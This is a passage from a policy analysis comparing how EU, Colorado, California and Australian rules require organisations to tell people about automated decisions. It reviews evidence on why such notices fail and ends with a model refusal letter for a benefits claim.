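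For California's rules to apply, the technology must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The agreement rate matters less there than whether the officer meets the three conditions described earlier, on her understanding, her analysis of other information and her authority. If she does, the retailer need not tell anyone about the score, even if it changed her mind in hundreds of cases. Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that a person who never departs from the recommendation may look like a rubber stamp, but this officer departs from it 100 times a year.

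The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has a wider trigger. For the act to apply, software must "materially influence" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The act can still apply when there is genuine human review.

The trigger's scope depends on rules that the state proposed in August. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out two possible tests. Under both, a score is presumed to have influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it beforehand and the result matches it, so the retailer would face this presumption in 1,900 cases. To rebut it under the stricter test, the retailer would need evidence that the score's role was trivial or nonexistent, such as a record of the officer's own judgment made before she saw the score. Under the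 looser test, it could instead show that she had the knowledge and authority to decide, and that she independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result. The looser test is close to California's approach, and a competent reviewer's involvement would again remove the need for notice.

Under the stricter test, an employer can avoid the duty by making its officers decide before they see the score, which also helps protect them from automation bias.

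Australia's rule covers a computer program that does something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision. The Law Society of NSW (2026) suggested judging this partly by how heavily people rely on the output and how likely they are to override it. According to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff* (2026), the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), considers that machine-learning outputs used in significant decisions generally meet this test unless people exercise extensive oversight and control.

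The table compares two officers who both follow the score 95% of the time.

| Trigger | Officer who reads every file | Officer who signs almost anything |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" automated (GDPR) | Probably not met, unless she draws strongly on the score | Met |
| "Substantially replace" (California) | Not met | Met |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado) | Probably met under the stricter draft, perhaps not under the looser one | Met |
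| "Substantially and directly related" (Australia) | Probably met, unless oversight is extensive | Met |

All four laws would cover the careless officer, but the retailer judges which kind of officer it has. An applicant who has never heard of the score cannot dispute that judgment, just as migrants could not with the Home Office's hidden recommendations. A rule requiring notice whenever the decision-maker saw an output about the person would be easier to check, because a computer log can record this. The rule would also require notice when the officer had done her job well, but the retailer would need to write only a sentence or two.

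A trigger can also be too wide. If every calculator and spell-checker required a notice, people would soon ignore notices, and Colorado sensibly excludes both. Its exclusion of tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review is riskier. A language model that cuts a 40-page file to one page and leaves out the doctor's letter may decide a claim without producing a score. Colorado's draft would treat any opinion or characterisation as an inference, so a summary that called an applicant unreliable might bring the tool within the act, but one that only omitted her best evidence probably would not. Canada's federal guide, by contrast, counts summaries.

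### When to tell people

An organisation can disclose its software at several moments, and each helps people do different things.

| Moment | Who is likely to notice | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Journalists, researchers, regulators | Question the system as a whole |
| Privacy policy | The few people who look for it | Ask what data the organisation holds |
| Before use | Most applicants, if it is on the form | Opt out, or send facts the software would lack |
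| With the decision | Nearly everyone who gets a letter | Ask for a review or contest the result |
| Some time after a refusal | People still pursuing the case | Correct data, or prepare a complaint |

People can use an opt-out only if they hear about it before the software runs. A right to review matters later, because applicants don't know when they apply whether they will need one. An applicant who reads about the software in March may have forgotten it by the time a refusal arrives in June, so she needs the information in the refusal letter, while she can still act on it.

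The time limit matters as much as the wording. Suppose an agency gives people 28 days from the decision to request a review, but the letter telling them that software was used arrives separately, on day 25. They then have three days to find their documents and request the review. The agency should either put the notice in the decision letter or start the 28 days when the notice arrives.

A public benefits agency would do best to give notice at several of these moments. It can publish a register entry for outsiders, put a sentence on the claim form asking for facts the software does not have, and give the full notice with any refusal. People who receive what they claimed need less, perhaps one line in the letter.

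### European rules

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell people that it makes solely automated decisions, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It must tell them when it collects their data, or normally within a month if the data came from elsewhere. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. The organisation does not have to repeat the information in a refusal letter.

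The Court of Justice explained in February 2025 what people can get under Article 15, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of the company's automated credit check. The court held that the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a long account of every step would be enough.

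The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might say, "We would have approved the loan if your record had shown no missed payments in the past year." A borrower who never missed a payment would then know what to dispute. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

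Together with the SCHUFA judgment, this means a refused borrower may be able to demand an explanation from the agency that scored her as well as from the lender. But she has to know the agency exists, and the answer may come slowly. The Austrian court referred its questions about a phone contract case to the EU's Court of Justice in 2022 and waited nearly three years for a ruling.

Some software may be too opaque to explain in this way. According to Mondaq, the Dutch data protection authority suggested in an April 2026 consultation draft that an organisation using an opaque language model may be practically unable to comply. Mondaq calls this one of the strictest positions so far, and notes that an organisation can still describe the data and policies it used even when it cannot reconstruct every computation.

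The EU's AI Act has a broader duty of notice. Under Article 26, organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people, even when a human makes the final decision. Article 86 gives people who suffer a significant adverse effect from such a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article gives people a right to have a human decide.

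The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) confirms that the main duties for systems in areas such as hiring, credit and benefits apply only from 2 December 2027. These include the duty to give notice. It is less clear when the right to an explanation applies, because it is in a separate chapter of the act but depends on the postponed rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A claimant should not count on that right before December 2027.

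### Colorado and California

Colorado's act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A business must give clear notice before it uses the software, but a prominent public notice near the point of contact, such as a link beside an application form, is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the business has 30 days to send her a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. It must also tell her how to get more information, correct her data and ask for a human review.

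The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) specify in unusual detail what this disclosure must contain. A business that charged a tenant a higher deposit because of a risk score would have to tell her the score, say 82 out of 100, and the data behind it. It could not simply cite "internal standards". If information was missing, it would have to say what it needed. A business that could not explain how the software influenced the decision would violate the rules, so some opaque systems could become unusable for these decisions.

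Under the same draft, a business that refuses someone because of incomplete information need not accept the missing documents until that person asks for a human review. A job applicant who misses this and simply emails her licence may achieve nothing, so the letter should tell her to request a review and attach the licence to the request.

The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The retailer described above rejected 1,668 people, including 84 whom the software had recommended for interview. If a tenth of those rejected asked for a review, at 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 56 hours a year. A large retailer would struggle to call that unreasonable. It might have a better argument if every rejected applicant asked, or if it had already filled the jobs.

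For now, the state cannot enforce any of this. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge the state's original AI law, and on 27 April the US District Court for the District of Colorado issued a *Minute Order* (2026) in the case. The order bars the attorney general from investigating or pursuing violations of that law or its replacement if they occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI need not file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, and The Legal 500 reported on 10 November that the state was still working on them.

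The order leaves the act in place but protects businesses according to when a violation occurs. A business that sends no notices in January therefore appears to be safe from the attorney general for those violations, even after the restriction ends. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice duties. People cannot sue under the act, though they can still bring claims under other laws, such as those against discrimination. Enforcement might be modest even without the order, since the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time post.

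California's rules also apply from 1 January 2027, but they focus on what people are told before the decision. According to the National Law Review, a business must explain why it uses the technology, what kinds of personal information go into it, what role people play, and how to opt out or why there is no opt-out. Afterwards, people can ask how the technology processed their information and how the business used the output.

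A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An opt-out lets a cautious applicant avoid the software altogether, while an appeal puts everyone through the software first and only those who object reach a human. The appeal is probably better for people who would never have thought to opt out, provided that the business reminds them of their right to appeal when it refuses them. It is worse for someone who already knows that the software cannot handle her case, such as an applicant with an unusual work history.

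Under a separate exception, an employer does not have to offer job applicants an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess whether they can do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer must still give notice and answer requests for information, according to Mondaq. A rejected applicant in California may therefore learn that software assessed her but have no right under these rules to ask for a person.

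California's regulators can at least impose fines. For 2025 and 2026, the maximum was $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation was intentional. If they counted each of the retailer's 2,000 applicants as a separate violation, the fine could exceed $5 million.

### Australia's privacy policies

From 10 December 2026, Australian government agencies and most businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to The Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), the policies must identify the kinds of personal information that the programs use, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds that programs substantially and directly inform. A blanket line such as "We may use AI when delivering our services" would probably not be enough, according to the article. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated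 decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* adds that the duty covers every relevant decision after that date, even if the organisation collected the data years before.

These rules do not give people a right to a review. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) reports that, according to the OAIC, the information should help people use rights they have under other rules, such as administrative law, discrimination law or the insurance industry's code of practice. The regulator also wants policies to help readers ask for more information and challenge a decision. That may work for a welfare recipient, who can already appeal, but a job applicant who suspects nothing unlawful may have no right to a review under any other law.

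The duty also applies to kinds of decisions, not individual cases, so an organisation can comply fully without ever telling a person it refused that the decision was automated. Australia's robodebt commission recommended that departments' websites carry a plain explanation and that people have a clear route to review. The new rules require something like the explanation but not the route to review.

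The table summarises the five sets of rules.

| Rules | Before the decision | After the decision | Route to a human | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Notice of solely automated decisions | Explanation on request | Yes, if the organisation relies on a contract or consent | In force |
| EU AI Act | Notice of high-risk systems, with no fixed moment for most people | Explanation on request | None | Notice from 2 December 2027 |
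| Colorado | Notice, which can be a public posting | Disclosure within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Review if commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027, with enforcement restricted |
| California | Notice with details | Explanation on request | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 |
| Australia | Privacy policy | Nothing further | None in these rules | 10 December 2026 |

None of the five laws guarantees that the refusal letter will mention the software. Colorado's comes closest, but its 30-day period may end after another deadline has passed. An organisation that wants people to use a right of review will have to do more than these laws require.

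### How notice fails in practice

New York City offers the best evidence of what happens when a law leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit and to notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tools. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that the law does not apply.

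For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Neither the researchers nor an applicant could tell which, so the researchers called the result "null compliance."

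The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. Part of the reason may be that complaints did not get through, since three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department, but applicants also cannot complain about a tool they don't know about.

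Public registers also rely on the organisation's own judgment, and they lack consequences for omissions. Britain made its register of government algorithms mandatory for central departments in early 2024, but it contained only 33 records in January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. In the EU, entries for high-risk systems used in policing and migration will go into a section that the public cannot read, although a wrong decision in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty. A migrant's lawyer who searches an incomplete register and finds nothing may wrongly assume that no software was involved.

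A notice may also appear where nobody reads it. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. The students had little at stake, and someone who has just lost a benefit will read the letter more closely. But Australia's new duty puts the information in the privacy policy, which most of these students skipped.

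The wording of a notice can mislead even people who read it. Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates how to request an alternative selection process, but the city's rules do not require employers to provide one. Colorado's sample sentences leave out the explanation of people's rights, which the business must add, and some could discourage people if used alone. One tells a student that an automated system was used in a decision about her scholarship and that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". A student who read no further might reasonably think that a human review had already taken place, even if the reviewer had spent two seconds on it.

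### Gaming and lower trust

Some organisations fear that people will cheat if they learn about the software. The risk depends on what the organisation discloses. If an agency reveals that it investigates claims above $5,000, a claimant can avoid investigation by claiming $4,999. Telling her only that software read her form doesn't show her how to deceive it.

What to disclose also depends on how people will respond. If a landlord discloses that missing rental history counts against applicants, they will send theirs in, and the landlord will make better decisions. If an employer discloses that its software gives higher scores for the word "leadership", applicants will add the word without becoming better leaders. The employer then has a reason to use a better measure, because recruitment advisers will eventually discover a weak one even if it is kept secret. Designers can also take cheating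 into account. In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020) found that decision rules that allowed for how hard each behaviour was to fake did better than ordinary ones when people knew the rules.

Fraud detection is the hardest case, and Colorado's act excludes technology used to prevent fraud. But the false accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands came from fraud-detection systems, so a complete exemption denies notice to some of the people who most need it. An agency can keep its selection rules secret while it investigates. Once it proposes to take money from someone, it should tell them that software flagged them, what evidence it has against them and how to reach a human. Innocent people need this information to answer the accusation, and it gives fraudsters little help.

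The objection about trust has some experimental support. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that, across 13 experiments, people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. An agency that keeps quiet therefore risks losing more trust, since it cannot expect to keep its software secret for ever while sending thousands of refusals.

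The amount of information people receive also affects their trust. In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course whose grades came from an algorithm that adjusted the marks their classmates gave them. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also received a short explanation of how it worked. Adding the detailed figures behind the grade removed this benefit. A refused claimant is in a similar position to a disappointed student, which supports giving a short account in the letter and further details to those who ask. However, the experiment was small, and a course grade matters less than rent.

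An agency should write its notice to make people check a refusal letter, not to win as much trust as possible. If its software is wrong in 15% of refusals, people who trust every refusal will lose money they are entitled to.

### A model notice for a refused claim

The invented agency's software has refused a claim for a back injury because it seems to have arrived after the 12-month limit. No officer has seen the case. The agency could write:

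> 1. We have refused your claim. A computer system made this decision, and no member of staff has read your claim.
> 2. The system calculated that you claimed more than 12 months after your injury, which is later than our rules normally allow.
> 3. It used two dates from your claim form: injury on 3 March 2025, claim received on 20 November 2026. It did not use your doctor's letter or anything else you sent.
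> 4. You can ask for a person to decide your claim by calling us, replying to this letter or having someone ask for you. You do not need to give a reason, and asking cannot harm your claim.
> 5. Please ask by 1 March 2027. If you miss this date because you were ill or this letter came late, please still ask and tell us why.
> 6. An officer will read everything you have sent, including anything new. She can correct the dates, accept a late claim if you had a good reason, and approve your payment. She does not have to follow the computer's decision.

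The first line must match what happened. If an officer saw the system's recommendation and then refused the claim, the agency should write, "Our computer system recommended refusing your claim. An officer saw this and made the decision." It should not say that the officer "checked" the claim unless its records show that the officer opened the file. It should also avoid "may have used", because the agency knows whether it used the system and the claimant does not.

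In the second line, the agency describes what the system did. Because the system applied a single rule, this description also gives the reason for the refusal. With a scoring tool, the agency would need to state what the system did and the reason separately. It might write that the system estimated how likely the injury was to be work-related, and then name the facts that lowered the estimate most. The product's name and version number can go on a web page for advisers, since few claimants could use them.

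The dates in the third line are especially useful to the claimant. If the injury really happened on 3 March 2026 and the software misread the year, she will see the mistake at once. "We used information from your claim form" would be equally true but would hide the mistake. Naming what the software did not read is just as important, because she may otherwise assume that somebody considered the doctor's letter and rejected it.

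For the fourth line, the agency needs a phone number that a trained person answers. Many people hesitate to complain to an organisation that pays them, so the letter tells them asking is safe. It lets them ask without giving reasons because a claimant may sense that a refusal is wrong before she can explain why. The agency should send the letter in the language it normally uses with her, and in a format she can read if she has a disability, as Colorado's draft would require of businesses.

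The letter gives the deadline as a date because "within 56 days" leaves people to work out when the period began. The agency dated this letter 4 January 2027, so the claimant has eight weeks, which should be enough for most people to get a document from a doctor. An agency that sends its letters late should set a later deadline.

From the last line, the claimant learns that the officer can excuse a late claim, and can judge whether a review is worth requesting. If the letter said only "You may request a review", a claimant might think the officer could only check the arithmetic or correct dates. A woman who knows that she claimed late, but was in hospital for most of the year, would then have no reason to ask. The agency must be sure that the officer has this power before it sends the letter. If the statute allows no exceptions to the 12-month limit, the agency has to remove the statement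 about excusing late claims.

The agency should test the letter before relying on it. It can show a draft to 30 claimants and ask each one who made the decision, what the system looked at and what they would do next. It can then send two versions to random halves of the people it refuses and compare how many of those wrongly refused ask for a review, using a sample of wrong refusals identified by the blind audit. This is a better measure than total requests, because a letter that frightens everyone into asking would fill the queue with correct refusals. If 10 of 100 wrongly refused people asked for a review after the old letter and 25 of 100 after the new one, the new letter works better. The agency should then correct the decisions for the people in both samples who never asked.
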